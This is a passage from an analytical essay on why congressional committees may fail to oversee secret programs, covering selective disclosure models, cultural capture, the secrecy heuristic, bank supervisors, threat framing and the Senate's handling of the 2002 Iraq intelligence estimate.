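That defense fails for most secret programs. A man who lives next to a polluting factory can smell the smoke and call his congressman. A taxpayer who worries about spy agencies can learn that the president requested $81.9 billion for the National Intelligence Program for fiscal year 2027, but the Senate Intelligence Committee put the details of its recommendations in a classified annex to its *Report to Accompany S. 4615, Intelligence Authorization Act for Fiscal Year 2027* (2026). The officials, employees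 and contractors who know more may lose their careers or go to prison if they tell an outsider, and a contractor who complains about one secret program may also lose the next contract.

*Learning from Oversight* (Lupia and McCubbins, 1994) later reworked the theory so that what Congress learns depends partly on how difficult it is for someone to raise an alarm. Difficulty makes an alarm more credible, since a person who risks prison to complain probably believes what he says. But few people will take that risk, and when no one complains, legislators can't tell whether the program is sound or its employees are afraid.

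People do sometimes raise the alarm about secret programs. According to the Congressional Research Service, the Church and Pike investigations followed press reports that the CIA had been watching Americans who opposed the Vietnam War. Edward Snowden's disclosures similarly led to the Amash vote. In both cases, secrecy delayed the alarm, because the surveillance had gone on for years before anyone outside found out.

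### What a missing report means

Without outside complaints, a committee has to judge a program by what its managers disclose and what they withhold. Economists have worked out what a careful person should conclude when someone who stands to gain shows no evidence. Their models assume that managers can withhold a report but can't forge one.

Managers gain little by withholding a report that overseers know exists. Sanford Grossman and Paul Milgrom both showed this in 1981. Suppose a test gives a weapon a grade from 1 to 10, with every grade equally likely. If all managers withheld their reports, overseers would assume the average grade, 5.5, so managers with a 6 or higher would show theirs. The managers still withholding reports would then have grades from 1 to 5, with an average of 3, so those with a 4 or 5 would show theirs too. The same reasoning then applies to managers with a 3, and then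 to those with a 2. Only managers with a 1 have no reason to show their reports, so overseers can assume that a withheld report contains the worst grade.

Ronald Dye showed in 1985 that this reasoning fails if overseers don't know whether a report exists. Managers with a bad report can then withhold it and appear to have none.

An example with invented numbers shows how much difference this makes. Suppose a program has a 30 percent chance of a serious fault, and let e be the chance that someone has tested it and written a report. The test is always right, and e is the same whether or not there is a fault. Managers show overseers the good reports and withhold the bad ones.

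If the program has a fault, the committee sees nothing, either because no one tested it or because the managers are hiding the result. If the program is sound, the committee sees nothing only when no report exists. Therefore

chance of a fault after silence = 0.3 / (0.3 + 0.7 × (1 − e))

The table applies this to 1,000 such programs.

| Chance that a report exists | Faulty, no report shown | Sound, no report shown | Sound, good report shown | Chance of a fault after silence |
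|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 300 | 0 | 700 | 100% |
| 0.5 | 300 | 350 | 350 | 46% |
| 0.1 | 300 | 630 | 70 | 32% |

The committee can identify every faulty program by its silence when each program is certain to have a report. But if only one program in ten has a report, silence raises the chance of a fault only from 30 percent to 32 percent.

Suppose the committee will stop a program if it thinks the chance of a serious fault is above 40 percent. It will then stop a program that discloses no report only if it believes the chance that a report exists is above about 36 percent. Managers who are hiding a bad report therefore want the committee to think that tests are rare. If half of all programs have reports but the committee believes that only a tenth do, it will estimate the risk at 32 percent and leave the program alone. The true risk is 46 percent, so by its own standard the committee should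 have stopped the program.

Overseers who know e can estimate the average fault rate correctly even when disclosure is selective. In the middle row, the 350 programs with good reports have no faults and the other 650 each have a 46 percent chance of one, so the average is still 30 percent. But the committee can't tell the 300 faulty programs from the 350 sound ones that nobody tested, so it has to treat them alike. It judges programs too favorably overall only if it underestimates e or ignores silence altogether.

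Secrecy probably makes both mistakes more likely. If a weapon isn't secret, legislators can often learn from published contracts, budgets or news reports that a test took place, even if they haven't seen the result. For a secret weapon, they may have only the managers' word about which tests took place. A committee with a complete list of tests, even without the results, could draw much better conclusions from a missing report.

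Real tests also give wrong results, which gives managers another way to select what they report. Suppose a faulty system has a one in five chance of passing any single test. If its managers run ten independent tests, they have an 89 percent chance of getting at least one pass, and they can show the committee only that result. A good report is then weak evidence unless the committee knows about the other nine tests.

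### Arguments that overseers cannot follow

So far, we have assumed that the committee understands whatever it sees. Hakenes and Schnabel (2013), in *Regulatory Capture by Sophistication*, model a regulator who may not. A bank looks for arguments against stricter regulation. Weak banks, which the regulator most wants to control, find it harder to produce such arguments, so a convincing argument should indicate a strong bank. But a sophisticated bank can more easily produce an argument so complex that the regulator may not understand it. Admitting this would make the regulator look less able and might harm his career. He therefore accepts the argument, and a weak bank gets the lighter regulation that only a strong one deserves.

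The regulator in this model only has to care what people think of his ability. No one bribes him, and he needn't like bankers. A congressional staff member who asks an engineer to explain a sensor for the third time may also worry about looking incompetent, and he can't take the engineer's slides to an outside professor for a second opinion unless the professor has the right clearance. Oversight is harder still when the builders can't fully explain how the system works either, as with large AI systems.

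The model may fit senators less well than it fits their staff. Voters don't expect a senator to be an engineer, and they won't find out what he failed to understand in a closed hearing, so he can ask a basic question there with less embarrassment than on television. But if the staff write most of the detailed recommendations, as they did in Sturtevant's time, their reluctance to look ignorant matters more than his.

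Complexity doesn't always lead to capture. *Bank Stress Testing* (Schneider, Strahan and Yang, 2023) examines the tests in which the Federal Reserve, the American central bank, estimates how large banks would fare in a crisis. The paper describes capture as plausible because the rules are complex and opaque and the costs fall on a few banks, but its results suggest that the tests have served the public interest. The Federal Reserve, however, employs hundreds of economists and builds its own models, so it can check a bank's argument in ways that a dozen budget staff can't. Its success suggests that the danger comes more from the gap in expertise between the two sides than from complexity itself.

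### What the committee can do about it

The committees can still issue subpoenas, which are legal orders to produce documents or testify, and they can refuse to authorize money. They also get help from whistleblowers and from inspectors general, who investigate waste and wrongdoing inside the agencies.

A subpoena works best when the committee already knows a document exists. The committee can demand "all test reports" without knowing of any, but it then depends on the agency to search its own files honestly. Committees' ordinary access to information has rested largely on custom. According to a history of intelligence-sharing published by the CIA, the agencies and the new committees agreed on ground rules in the 1970s but wrote none of them down, and twenty years later there were still no formal rules. Access nevertheless improved greatly, according to the same history. Congress saw relatively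 little intelligence before the investigations of 1975 and 1976, and more and more of it afterwards.

Control of the budget is probably the stronger power, because a committee can use it to create information as well as demand it. If legislators pay for an independent test and require the result by a certain date, they know that a report exists, and the managers cannot claim that no test was done. The committee can also withhold money until the report arrives, but that threat works only if the committee is willing to stop the program and other committees will support it. In the satellite case that Zegart described, the appropriators kept funding a program that the Senate Intelligence Committee had voted to end.

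Inspectors general have clearances, staff and access to an agency's files, so they can find documents that no legislator would know to request. But they work within the executive branch, and some lack important powers. In June 2026, Christopher Fox, the inspector general for the whole intelligence community, argued that his office's lack of law enforcement authority had inhibited oversight, Federal News Network reported. The House committee's bill would give him the authority that inspectors general in cabinet departments have.

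Whistleblowers can tell a committee what it most needs to know, that a hidden report exists. To protect secrets, a 1998 law required intelligence employees who wanted to approach the intelligence committees directly to first notify the head of their agency, through the inspector general, and then follow the agency's directions for making contact securely. An agency could delay a complaint by being slow to give those directions. The Senate Intelligence Committee's *Intelligence Authorization Act for Fiscal Year 2027* (2026) includes a section on giving whistleblowers the directions promptly.

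Each of these powers helps most when someone already suspects a problem and wants to pursue it, but better access to information doesn't create that motivation. The Joint Committee on Atomic Energy had unusually strong legal rights to information and still became known as a champion of the nuclear program.

### The David Rush case

In July 2026 the House Intelligence Committee (2026) approved a ban on concealing financial information from the congressional intelligence committees, as part of its 2027 bill. It cited the case of David Rush as evidence of waste, fraud and abuse in classified budgets.

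Rush was a senior official in the CIA's Directorate of Science and Technology, which makes technical tools for spies. He pleaded guilty to one count of wire fraud on October 6, 2026. According to the Los Angeles Times' *Former CIA official accused of stealing $40M in gold bars pleads guilty* (2026), a court filing says he invented a "highly classified" program to justify buying luxury property in Florida and a "sensitive government activity" to obtain hundreds of gold bars worth more than $40 million. The Justice Department put the government's total losses at about $194 million.

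The Spokesman-Review's *CIA officer accused of stealing gold allegedly created fake ‘black box’ spy* gives more detail, citing unnamed people familiar with the investigation. They said Rush set up the fake program as a special access program and formally admitted two colleagues, which prevented them from discussing it with anyone else. They said he then persuaded one of them to transfer millions of dollars to the program through a contract he had made up. It was unclear whether the two colleagues knew the program was fake, or how Rush could have created it without his superiors' approval. His guilty plea doesn't confirm all of these claims.

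This was a case of fraud, and the published accounts don't suggest that Rush tried to influence the committee. It is relevant here because the rules that protect real secret programs apparently also protected an imaginary one. His colleagues were best placed to raise an alarm, but they couldn't ask whether anyone else had heard of the program.

It is less clear that a ban on concealment would have stopped Rush. He deceived his own agency, and its leaders couldn't knowingly conceal a fraud they hadn't discovered. Another provision in the bill requires intelligence leaders to give Congress the full cost of every program. That might have done more, because someone would have had to match the money to a program that staff could ask about. The CIA's director said that an internal investigation found the evidence and that the agency referred the matter to the FBI. The House committee then used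 the scandal to demand more information from the agencies, which would be surprising if it had become their champion.

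## Does joining a cleared circle change how overseers judge the program?

Two of David Rush's colleagues reportedly could not ask anyone outside his invented program about it. Legislators who join an intelligence committee accept a similar but milder rule. They can discuss a secret program only with others who have access to it, many of whom work for the program. Talking with these insiders could change how legislators judge the program through cultural capture, even if nobody bribes them or hides a report.

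Older theories of regulation assume that an official either serves his material interest or does what he believes is right, but Kwak notes that they don't explain where his beliefs come from. In his account, officials are more likely to adopt a position if it comes from someone they see as part of their own group, someone of higher status, or someone in their social network. For example, a government lawyer might meet a bank's lawyer who went to the same law school, earns several times as much, and whose children go to school with his. All three influences would then act on him at once, though each can also act alone.

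### Who counts as one of us

Psychologists and economists often sort people into "minimal groups", either at random or by a trivial characteristic, and watch how they treat each other. Kwak cites a study in which Yan Chen and Sherry Xin Li found that participants gave more money to members of their own group, rewarded them more readily and punished them less. Shaun Hargreaves Heap and Daniel Zizzo found that participants trusted members of their own group more and were more trustworthy toward them. Random sorting rules out the possibility that people favored each other for something they already had in common.

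Lorenz Goette, David Huffman and Stephan Meier found the same thing outside the laboratory, among trainee officers whom the Swiss army had assigned to platoons at random. The officers were more trusting and more trustworthy toward members of their own platoon than toward members of other platoons. The comparison with oversight is limited, because platoon members train together every day and a senator may see a program's managers for only a few hours a year.

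A clearance also divides people into those who may know about a program and those who may not. Kwak describes a 2010 visit to a large financial company by staff setting up a new federal consumer protection bureau. An executive introduced himself to someone he took for one of the visitors. "No, I'm one of you," replied the person, who worked for the company's usual bank regulator. A committee staff member could likewise feel like one of the program's insiders when a reporter or an uncleared colleague asks about it.

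But legislators also belong to other groups, including their party, their state's delegation and Congress itself. Kwak notes that people act on whichever membership is most prominent at the moment. He cites an experiment in which Asian-American women performed differently on a math test depending on whether researchers had subtly reminded them of their ethnicity or their sex. Psychologists have had trouble repeating many results of this kind, but the general point is plausible. In a closed hearing, a senator might think of himself as one of the few people who know about a satellite. If the agency has just sent its documents three months late, he is more likely to think of himself as a member of Congress whom the executive branch is ignoring.

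Clearances are probably a bigger part of staffers' identity than of legislators'. Daniel Ellsberg, a former military analyst, leaked the Pentagon Papers, a secret history of the Vietnam War. In an interview on the National Security Archive's website, he says that people with clearances have often spent a lifetime showing that they can keep secrets, and that being trusted becomes part of their identity. Legislators get their access by winning an election, so they have less reason to define themselves by it.

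Identity can also make an overseer harder to win over. Kwak contrasts bank regulators with officials at the Environmental Protection Agency, many of whom joined because they cared about the environment and expect to stand up to polluters. A legislator who joined an intelligence committee because he worried about government surveillance would have a similar reason to resist the agencies.

### Status and secret knowledge

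Sheryl Ball and Catherine Eckel gave people a trivia quiz and then named some of them "stars". People thought their scores had decided who became a star, but the choice was effectively random. The participants then played a bargaining game in which one player proposes how to split some money, and both get nothing if the other refuses. Stars received larger offers. In related market experiments, high-status players did better even when everyone could see that status was random.

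People also copy those with high status. Kwak describes a culture in which people listen more to great turtle hunters on public affairs, although hunting turtles doesn't show any skill in politics. He adds that status matters more on subjects that people find hard to learn about themselves. Before the financial crisis, for example, regulators who couldn't follow a new mathematical model of risk knew that famous economists supported it.

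Intelligence officials and weapons scientists have a different kind of status from bankers. Bunk's *Daniel Ellsberg Is Still Thinking About the Papers* describes a classified world in which a person's clearances determine his rank. A senator outranks almost everyone who testifies to him, and agency heads need his vote on the budget, so he may not defer to them on most questions. He is more likely to defer on technical or operational matters, especially if he is new to the committee. He may also enjoy knowing things other senators don't, which gives him a reason to stay on good terms with the managers who tell him.

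### Who is watching in a closed room

In November 2009 the finance blogger Steve Randy Waldman attended a meeting with US Treasury officials. He felt flattered, left more sympathetic to them, and wrote that he had been "corrupted, a little". Kwak, who went to a similar meeting a few months later, notes that the guests received no material benefit other than cookies.

This kind of pressure grows when others can see what a person does and will meet that person again. Alexandre Mas and Enrico Moretti found that a supermarket cashier's speed depended on the speed of the cashiers behind her, who could watch her work. The effect disappeared when their shifts rarely overlapped, which suggests that she cared about the opinion of people she would see often.

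A senator who asks a hostile question in a closed hearing annoys the program's officials as much as he would on television, and he will face them again next year. Voters can't see the hearing, so the question wins him no support at home. But his colleagues are also in the room, and he might want their respect more than the agency's friendship.

Kwak expects cultural capture to matter most when officials resemble the people they regulate and know many of them, when the industry has high status and a social purpose that officials can share, and when the issues are technically complex. National defense meets most of these conditions. He also expects cultural capture to matter more when law or publicity makes bribery difficult. Friendship and prestige may therefore be more useful to an intelligence agency than to its contractors, who can also give money.

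### Cognitive capture and the difficulty of proof

In a 2008 paper for a Federal Reserve conference, Buiter used cognitive capture to help explain how the Fed had responded to the growing financial panic. In the passage Kwak quotes, officials take on the industry's outlook "as if by osmosis". Overseers could absorb only part of a program's outlook. A senator might accept an agency's estimate of how many missiles another country has while still wanting to cut the agency's budget. He would be much closer to cognitive capture if he assumed that whatever was good for the agency was good for the country.

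Adair Turner, who chaired Britain's financial regulator, used a similar phrase for supervisors who work with a bank to solve problems instead of enforcing the rules. A committee's staff might do the same by spending months helping to get a delayed satellite through the budget process without asking why it was late.

Kwak concedes that in most cases nobody can prove that cultural capture decided the outcome. People usually have several possible reasons for a belief, and cultural capture mostly strengthens beliefs that already have plausible arguments behind them. An experimenter could test one influence at a time, but nobody can assign senators to committees at random. Kwak argues that ignoring cultural capture because it is hard to prove would leave the public protected only against bribery and similar favors. That is a good argument for taking precautions, but it doesn't justify accusing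 a particular committee of being captured.

Even a proven change in overseers' outlook might not be capture as Carpenter and Moss define it, because they require intent. Governments create clearances to protect secrets, and any solidarity among clearance holders may be a side effect. The case for capture would be stronger if a program's managers used access to win legislators over, for example by admitting friendly members early and making skeptics wait. The access lists would then provide some evidence of this.

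### Ellsberg's warning to Kissinger

Mother Jones' *Daniel Ellsberg on the Limits of Knowledge* (2010) reports that Ellsberg was advising Henry Kissinger on the Vietnam War in late 1968, when Kissinger was about to enter government for the first time. Ellsberg had worked for the Pentagon and for RAND, a research organization close to it. In his memoir, *Secrets*, he describes warning Kissinger about the fifteen or twenty special clearances Kissinger would soon receive. TaoSecurity's *Daniel Ellsberg on Secrets* (2015) reprints the passage.

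Ellsberg predicted that Kissinger would first be exhilarated by so much new information, then feel like a fool for having written about these subjects for years without it. After about two weeks he would get used to it and start to think that everyone else was a fool. It would take him two or three years to notice that secret information leaves out a great deal and is often wrong.

By then, Ellsberg said, Kissinger would find it very hard to learn from anyone without the same clearances. Whenever such a person advised him, he would wonder whether the advice would change if the person knew what he knew. This is so tiring, Ellsberg warned, that eventually "you give it up and just stop listening". Kissinger would also have to lie to these people about what he knew, so he would think mainly about what he wanted them to believe.

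Ellsberg said he had seen this happen to his superiors, his colleagues and himself. But his account is the recollection of one well-known opponent of official secrecy, and it concerns people who worked with secrets all day. Members of an intelligence committee spend most of their week on farm bills, fund-raising and other business with people who have no clearances.

Overseers can be right to discount an uncleared person's advice. If a historian thinks a foreign leader wants peace, but a senator has read an intercepted order to attack, the senator should trust the order. But he may get into the habit of discounting outsiders even on questions where secrets make no difference. For example, a physicist can explain why a certain kind of sensor fails in the cold without knowing which satellite carries it.

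### Do people trust a document more because it is secret?

*The Secrecy Heuristic* (Travers, Van Boven and Judd, 2014) tested part of Ellsberg's warning in three experiments. In the first, people making recommendations about foreign political candidates gave more weight to information when they believed it was secret.

The second experiment used two real government papers from 1995 about whether the United States should stop a sale of fighter jets, which the Lowy Institute identifies as a sale from Belarus to Peru. The State Department's paper favored intervening, and the National Security Council's paper opposed it. The researchers told some participants that the first paper had been classified and others that the second had been. On average, participants thought better of the paper they believed had been secret. *Do Intel Analysts Believe Info Is Good Just Because It's Secret?* (Richey,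 2013) reports mean quality ratings of 7.46 for secret information and 6.93 for public information on a scale from 1 to 11, a gap of only about 5 percent of the scale.

In the third experiment, everyone read the same 1978 memo, written by members of the National Security Council, about selling fighter jets to Taiwan. *Secret Information Is More Trusted* (Schneier, 2013) quotes the researchers' account, which reports that people who thought the memo had been secret considered it more accurate, important and useful, and considered the Council's actions wiser. The finding about the Council's actions matters more for oversight, because a committee has to judge what a program does as well as what it reports.

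A commenter on Richey's article, citing the paper's figures, said the differences were statistically significant and gave a correlation of 0.41 (p = 0.003) between people's ratings of the information and of the decision. If those numbers are right, they imply a sample of only about fifty people. No one seems to have published a direct replication. A related paper, *Unnamed but Reassuring* (2024), argues that statements by unnamed officials can raise public support for using force because people infer that the policy is succeeding, but it concerns partly secret information and the general public.

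Another comment on Richey's article, signed Dick Heuer, objected to calling the preference a bias, because secret reports might be more accurate than newspaper articles, in which case people would be right to trust them more. Several readers of Schneier's article made the similar point that officials may write more frankly when they don't expect the public to read their words. The experiments show that the word "secret" changes how people judge an identical text, but they can't show that it makes their judgment worse.

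In a committee, though, the effect would often favor the program. Its managers usually present classified evidence, while outside critics can offer only public evidence, so giving secret evidence even a little extra weight would repeatedly help the managers. A critic inside the agency would benefit just as much if his classified memo reached the committee.

Experience may not remove the preference for classified information. A paper from the National Intelligence University (2023), which trains intelligence officers, describes a strong preference for classified over public information among the American intelligence agencies, sometimes at the expense of accuracy. A legislator who learns from these officers how to read intelligence could pick up the same preference.

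### What happened to bank supervisors

Bank supervision is the closest well-studied comparison to the oversight of secret programs. Supervisors examine confidential records, depend on the banks for much of what they know, and often come from the banking industry.

Veltrop and de Haan (2014), in *I Just Cannot Get You Out of My Head*, sent an anonymous electronic questionnaire to everyone responsible for supervision at the Dutch central bank and the Dutch financial markets authority, and analyzed 254 responses. On average, the supervisors had worked in the financial sector for 4.9 years before joining. The survey measured identification with that sector by asking, for example, whether criticism of it felt like a personal insult and whether they usually called it "we". The average score was 3.22 out of 7, so most supervisors probably did not identify strongly with the sector.

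Supervisors who had spent longer in the industry identified with it somewhat more. After adjusting for other differences, Veltrop and de Haan found that supervisors who identified more with the industry reported doing their jobs less well. Each standard deviation of identification was associated with performance 0.17 to 0.20 standard deviations lower, depending on the model. The relationship disappeared among supervisors who identified strongly with their own profession.

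This is weaker evidence of capture than it first appears. Without the adjustments, identification and performance were almost uncorrelated (−0.05). The adjustments could be right, because people who identified with the industry also tended to identify with their profession, and professional identity was associated with better performance. But the supervisors rated themselves by guessing what their bosses would say, and the questions asked whether they completed their duties adequately, so a supervisor who was far too lenient with banks could honestly have given himself a high score.

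Veltrop and de Haan also doubt that moving supervisors to new posts every few years would help, because they say time spent as a supervisor did not affect identification with the industry. Their regression results, however, show a small but statistically significant positive relationship between the two. If it is real, supervisors came to identify slightly more with the banks over time, which would give some support to term limits for legislators on intelligence committees.

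The Federal Reserve Bank of New York offers an example of what such deference might look like from inside. In 2009 its president asked David Beim, a finance professor at Columbia University, to examine why its supervisors had missed so much before the financial crisis. After interviewing staff, Beim criticized excessive deference to banks and a reluctance to disagree with superiors. One person told him they had seen capture set in within three weeks of starting the job.

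Carmen Segarra, a lawyer, joined the New York Fed in 2011 to examine Goldman Sachs and lost her job after about seven months. She had secretly recorded about 46 hours of conversations, and the nonprofit news organization ProPublica and the radio program *This American Life* published excerpts in 2014. In one, a senior supervisor described a Goldman transaction as legal but shady. After the team met with Goldman about it, a colleague worried that too much criticism might discourage the bank from telling them about such transactions. Segarra said she was fired for refusing to soften her findings about Goldman's policy on conflicts of interest. The New York Fed denied this, and a court dismissed her lawsuit.

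A committee that needs an agency's cooperation to learn anything would recognize the colleague's worry. That worry could come from depending on others for information as easily as from friendship. The excerpts may not be typical, since a dismissed employee recorded them. Beim drew on a wider range of people, but he was looking for an explanation after the supervisors had failed.

Legislators should be better protected from capture than bank examiners are. An examiner may work every day inside the bank he supervises and spend his whole career among financiers. Unlike an examiner, a senator has voters, several other committees, and a party whose leaders might want him to attack the agency he oversees. The Dutch results suggest that a strong rival identity can cancel the effect of sympathy with the industry. But being a Democrat or a Republican may not work in the same way as being a professional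 supervisor, since party loyalty can also lead a member to defend an agency.

Committee staff resemble examiners more closely than members do. They work on intelligence full time, their careers depend on their clearances, and some have worked for the agencies they now oversee. If cultural capture affects an intelligence committee, it may therefore reach the members through the staff who draft their recommendations.

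### Staff who used to work for the agencies

The intelligence committees don't seem to publish regular figures on how many of their staff come from the agencies. In the Netherlands, about half of financial supervisors come from the financial industry, according to Veltrop and de Haan. People do move between the committees and the agencies in both directions. Sturtevant went from the CIA to the Senate committee's staff, while George Tenet directed that staff and later ran the CIA. Porter Goss was a CIA officer before he entered Congress, where he chaired the House committee, and he then ran the CIA.

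Kwak argues that this sort of movement affects even people who don't want to change jobs. It creates friendships between officials and those they regulate, and it makes the two groups look like the same people at different points in their careers.

A former employee also knows things a committee won't learn from briefings, such as which tests an agency normally runs and where it keeps the results. The earlier example of the missing report, with its invented numbers, can show how this expertise might weigh against bias. In that example, a committee that thought tests were rare estimated a 32 percent risk of a serious fault, below its 40 percent limit, and let the program continue.

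Suppose a former agency engineer joins the staff and knows that half of such programs have a test report. The committee then raises its estimate to 46 percent and stops the program. But suppose the engineer also thinks highly of his old colleagues and persuades the committee to lower its starting estimate of the share of their programs with serious faults from 30 percent to 20 percent. The final estimate is then 33 percent, and the program continues. His expertise changes the decision only if he leaves the committee's starting estimate above 25 percent.

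Some former employees have been very tough on their old agencies. Alissa Starzak, a former CIA lawyer, and Daniel Jones, a former FBI analyst, helped lead the Senate committee's investigation of the CIA's interrogation program, and the committee's eventual report severely criticized the CIA. This example doesn't show that most former employees are independent, because people who leave an agency to work for its overseers may have been more critical of it than those who stayed.

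## What does framing a program as national security add?

Money, reliance on briefings and loyalty to others with security clearances can lead a committee to favor a program that nobody considers urgent. For example, a contract to maintain old satellite ground stations may be secret even though no senator thinks it could decide a war. A program can also be urgent without being secret. American leaders presented the Apollo moon landings as a race against the Soviet Union, yet reporters watched the launches and critics publicly attacked the cost. Weapons and intelligence programs usually combine secrecy with national-security framing, so people can easily mistake the effects of one for those of the other.

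### How a threat changes the rules

Barry Buzan, Ole Wæver and Jaap de Wilde set out the theory of securitization in their 1998 book *Security: A New Framework for Analysis*. According to Critical Legal Thinking's *Key Concept* (2025), they kept the traditional idea that security concerns survival, but applied it to the environment, the economy, society and politics as well as military affairs. They also shifted attention from the threats themselves to how people turn an issue into a matter of security.

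In their account, a speaker declares a threat to the survival of something people value, such as the nation. If the audience accepts this claim, it will also accept what Stritzel (2007), quoting Buzan and Wæver, calls "urgent and exceptional measures". E-International Relations quotes the book's comparison of this declaration to making a promise or naming a ship, where saying the words performs the act.

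A committee that oversees a secret program is one such audience. It normally expects managers to test a weapon before buying it in quantity, and to give it time to read the budget. If the managers say that an adversary will have the same weapon in two years, they are asking the committee to give up some of these safeguards. If the committee refuses, the attempt at securitization has failed. The theory explains how people come to set the rules aside, but a committee can't use it to judge whether the threat is real.

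Writers on threat inflation take up that question. Kaufmann (2004), in *Threat Inflation and the Failure of the Marketplace of Ideas*, lists four signs of it, any one of which is enough:

- claims that go beyond what disinterested experts would find plausible
- a consistent run of worst-case claims about facts that have little to do with one another
- a lower standard of proof for alarming evidence than for reassuring evidence
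- circular reasoning

His example of the last is that American officials cited Saddam Hussein's hostile intentions as evidence that he had banned weapons, and the weapons as evidence of his intentions.

The Cato Institute's *Alarums and Excursions* explains threat inflation much as Olson explained lobbying. The few groups that benefit from an expansive foreign policy exaggerate threats to promote themselves. On this view, threat inflation is a tool of economic capture. Freedman's *War in Iraq* (2004) describes a long tradition of overstatement by people preparing the public for sacrifice. Some of them may have believed they were serving the public.

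### Why capture becomes harder to see

Carpenter and Moss's test for capture is fairly easy to apply when a railroad wants high rates and its customers want low ones. But if the country's survival depends on a missile, the budget the missile's managers want looks the same as the defense the public needs. A committee that gives the managers everything they ask for would have much the same record whether it was captured or doing its job. A critic who wants to show capture should therefore look at how the committee handled narrower matters, such as a contractor's overcharging or a hidden test failure, rather than at its general support for the program.

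Framing a program as national security also weakens the critics on whom capture theory relies. Kaufmann draws on work by Kenneth Arrow and William Riker, who studied how politicians can turn a losing side into a winning one by changing the subject. Suppose nine members of a fifteen-member committee think a weapon costs too much. Its supporters would lose a vote on price, so they ask instead whether the country can risk letting an adversary get ahead. If four of the nine care more about that risk than the price, the weapon wins ten votes to five, although nobody has changed their mind about the cost. Kaufmann notes that this can work even on people who understand what is happening.

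National security is also awkward to debate. Kaufmann argues that patriotism makes it hard to say in public that a foreign opponent may not be hostile, and that politicians can't risk looking soft on national security. A critic of an urgent weapon has to worry about being accused of helping an enemy, unlike the barge operators who complained about the Interstate Commerce Commission. Framing can therefore discourage complaints even when everyone knows that the program exists.

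### Blame for blocking and blame for approving

A legislator who blocks a program the country turns out to need may take the blame for a defeat. If he approves a useless one, the public may never find out, and if it does, he can point out that others voted for it too.

An example shows how this might affect his choice. Let p be the chance that the country needs the program, and let B be the blame he faces if he blocks it and the country did need it. Let A be the blame for approving a useless program, and d the chance that the public finds out it was useless. Approving is the safer choice for him when

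p × B > (1 − p) × d × A

which is the same as

p > d × A / (B + d × A)

The table assumes that A is 20 and that a defeat always leads to an investigation that identifies whoever blocked the program. All the numbers are invented.

| Program | B | d | Approving is safer if p is above |
|---|---|---|---|
| Open, not framed as urgent | 20 | 0.5 | 33% |
| Secret, not framed as urgent | 20 | 0.1 | 9% |
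| Open, framed as urgent | 100 | 0.5 | 9% |
| Secret, framed as urgent | 100 | 0.1 | 2% |

Framing and secrecy have equal effects here only because each changes one number by a factor of five. With both, the legislator protects himself by approving any program with more than about a 2 percent chance of being necessary. If voting with his colleagues cuts his blame for a useless program from 20 to 5, that threshold falls to about 0.5 percent.

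High stakes justify approving a program that probably won't be needed. Suppose the numbers for blame match the real harm, so that a useless program does 20 units of harm to the public and the lack of a necessary one does 100. The public would then want the program whenever p was above 20/120, or about 17 percent. But high stakes don't justify a threshold as low as 2 percent, because waste harms the public just as much when nobody discovers it.

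The result also depends on how likely an investigation is to reveal to the public who blocked a secret program. If that chance were only one in ten, the last figure in the table would rise from 2 percent to 17 percent. Secrecy biases the legislator toward approval only if the public is more likely to learn who blocked a program after a defeat than to learn who approved a program that proved wasteful. That seems likely, since defeats are hard to hide, but a committee's records might stay closed even after a defeat.

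### The October 2002 estimate on Iraq

The vote to authorize war against Iraq is a partial test. The war was a public policy, not a secret program, but much of the evidence for it was classified, and senators could read more of that evidence than the public could.

Kaufmann says that before 2002 most experts saw Iraq as a danger to its neighbors that the United States could contain. The Bush administration shifted the debate to whether Hussein would attack Americans directly, perhaps through terrorists. More than 30 senators and 100 representatives attended hearings on Iraq between July and October 2002. According to Kaufmann, none of them questioned the administration's claims about Hussein's intentions or his supposed nuclear program.

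Members of the Senate Intelligence Committee did, however, ask awkward questions in a closed meeting in late summer 2002. Bob Graham, then the committee's chairman, recalled in a 2006 Frontline interview, *Sen. Bob Graham*, that several members asked CIA director George Tenet what the National Intelligence Estimate on Iraq's weapons said. Such an estimate gives the combined judgment of all the intelligence agencies and records their disagreements. Tenet replied that nobody had written one. The committee demanded one over his objections that his staff had too much other work.

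Such estimates commonly take months, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Key Revisions Were Made to CIA Document*, but officials finished this one in a few weeks. They sent the first draft to the agencies on September 23, approved the final text on October 1 and didn't ask outside experts to review it. One of the officials in charge later said outsiders would have been "an amen chorus". The Senate voted 77 to 23 for war on October 11.

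The full 92-page estimate contained important dissents. The State Department's intelligence bureau and the Department of Energy doubted that some aluminum tubes Iraq was trying to buy were for making nuclear weapons. Kaufmann counts forty caveats and dissents that the administration kept secret when it released part of the estimate before the vote. The public version left out, for example, the classified text's acknowledgment that there was "little specific information" about Iraq's stock of chemical weapons. Prados (2008), in *PR Push for Iraq War Preceded Intelligence Findings*, reports that officials had drafted a version of the public paper in July, before the committee asked for an estimate.

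Few senators seem to have read the classified text. For *Few senators read Iraq NIE report*, The Hill contacted senators who had taken part in the vote. Twenty-two said they had read the whole document beforehand, and 38 said they had not or could not remember. The Washington Post had earlier put the number at six, citing sign-in logs, but the Intelligence Committee said no such record existed. A former senior staff member was certain the true figure was below ten. The count of 22 may be too high, because by the time of the survey nobody wanted to admit skipping the document.

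Some of those who hadn't read it told The Hill that they weren't alone, an instance of the shared blame in the example above. Senator Ben Nelson said he didn't think anybody had read all of it. John Kerry read only the summary because senior administration officials had briefed him in person, so he relied on people who wanted the war to tell him the evidence for it.

### What the committee found afterwards

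The Senate Select Committee on Intelligence unanimously approved its *Report on the U.S. Intelligence Community's Prewar Intelligence Assessments on Iraq* in July 2004. The report concluded that most of the major judgments in the prewar intelligence estimate either overstated the underlying intelligence or were not supported by it. It also found that the agencies had not explained to policymakers how uncertain those judgments were. The committee blamed "group think", a shared assumption that Iraq had active weapons programs, which led analysts to treat ambiguous evidence as proof and to play down evidence against the assumption. When United Nations inspectors returned to Iraq in November 2002 and found no active programs, many analysts decided that Iraq had deceived the inspectors.

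Like the legislator in the example, the analysts had more to fear from missing a threat than from exaggerating one. They had underestimated Iraq's nuclear program before the 1991 Gulf War and had recently faced criticism for failing to detect the September 11 plot. The committee thought both experiences had made them more inclined to see weapons.

Capture would require that someone set out to mislead the Senate, which is harder to establish. The committee found no evidence that political pressure caused the exaggeration, but CNN (2004) reported that committee members disagreed about whether officials had pressed analysts toward certain conclusions. Kaufmann cites many intelligence officials who complained of such pressure. A follow-up investigation found that the intelligence available at the time did not support several of the administration's specific claims, according to Arms Control Today's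 *Senate Committee Completes Iraq Intel Probe*. The 2004 report also focused on the agencies. Most senators had voted for the war, so the committee had some reason to focus on the analysts' mistakes rather than on how carefully its colleagues had read the intelligence.

### The chairman who voted no

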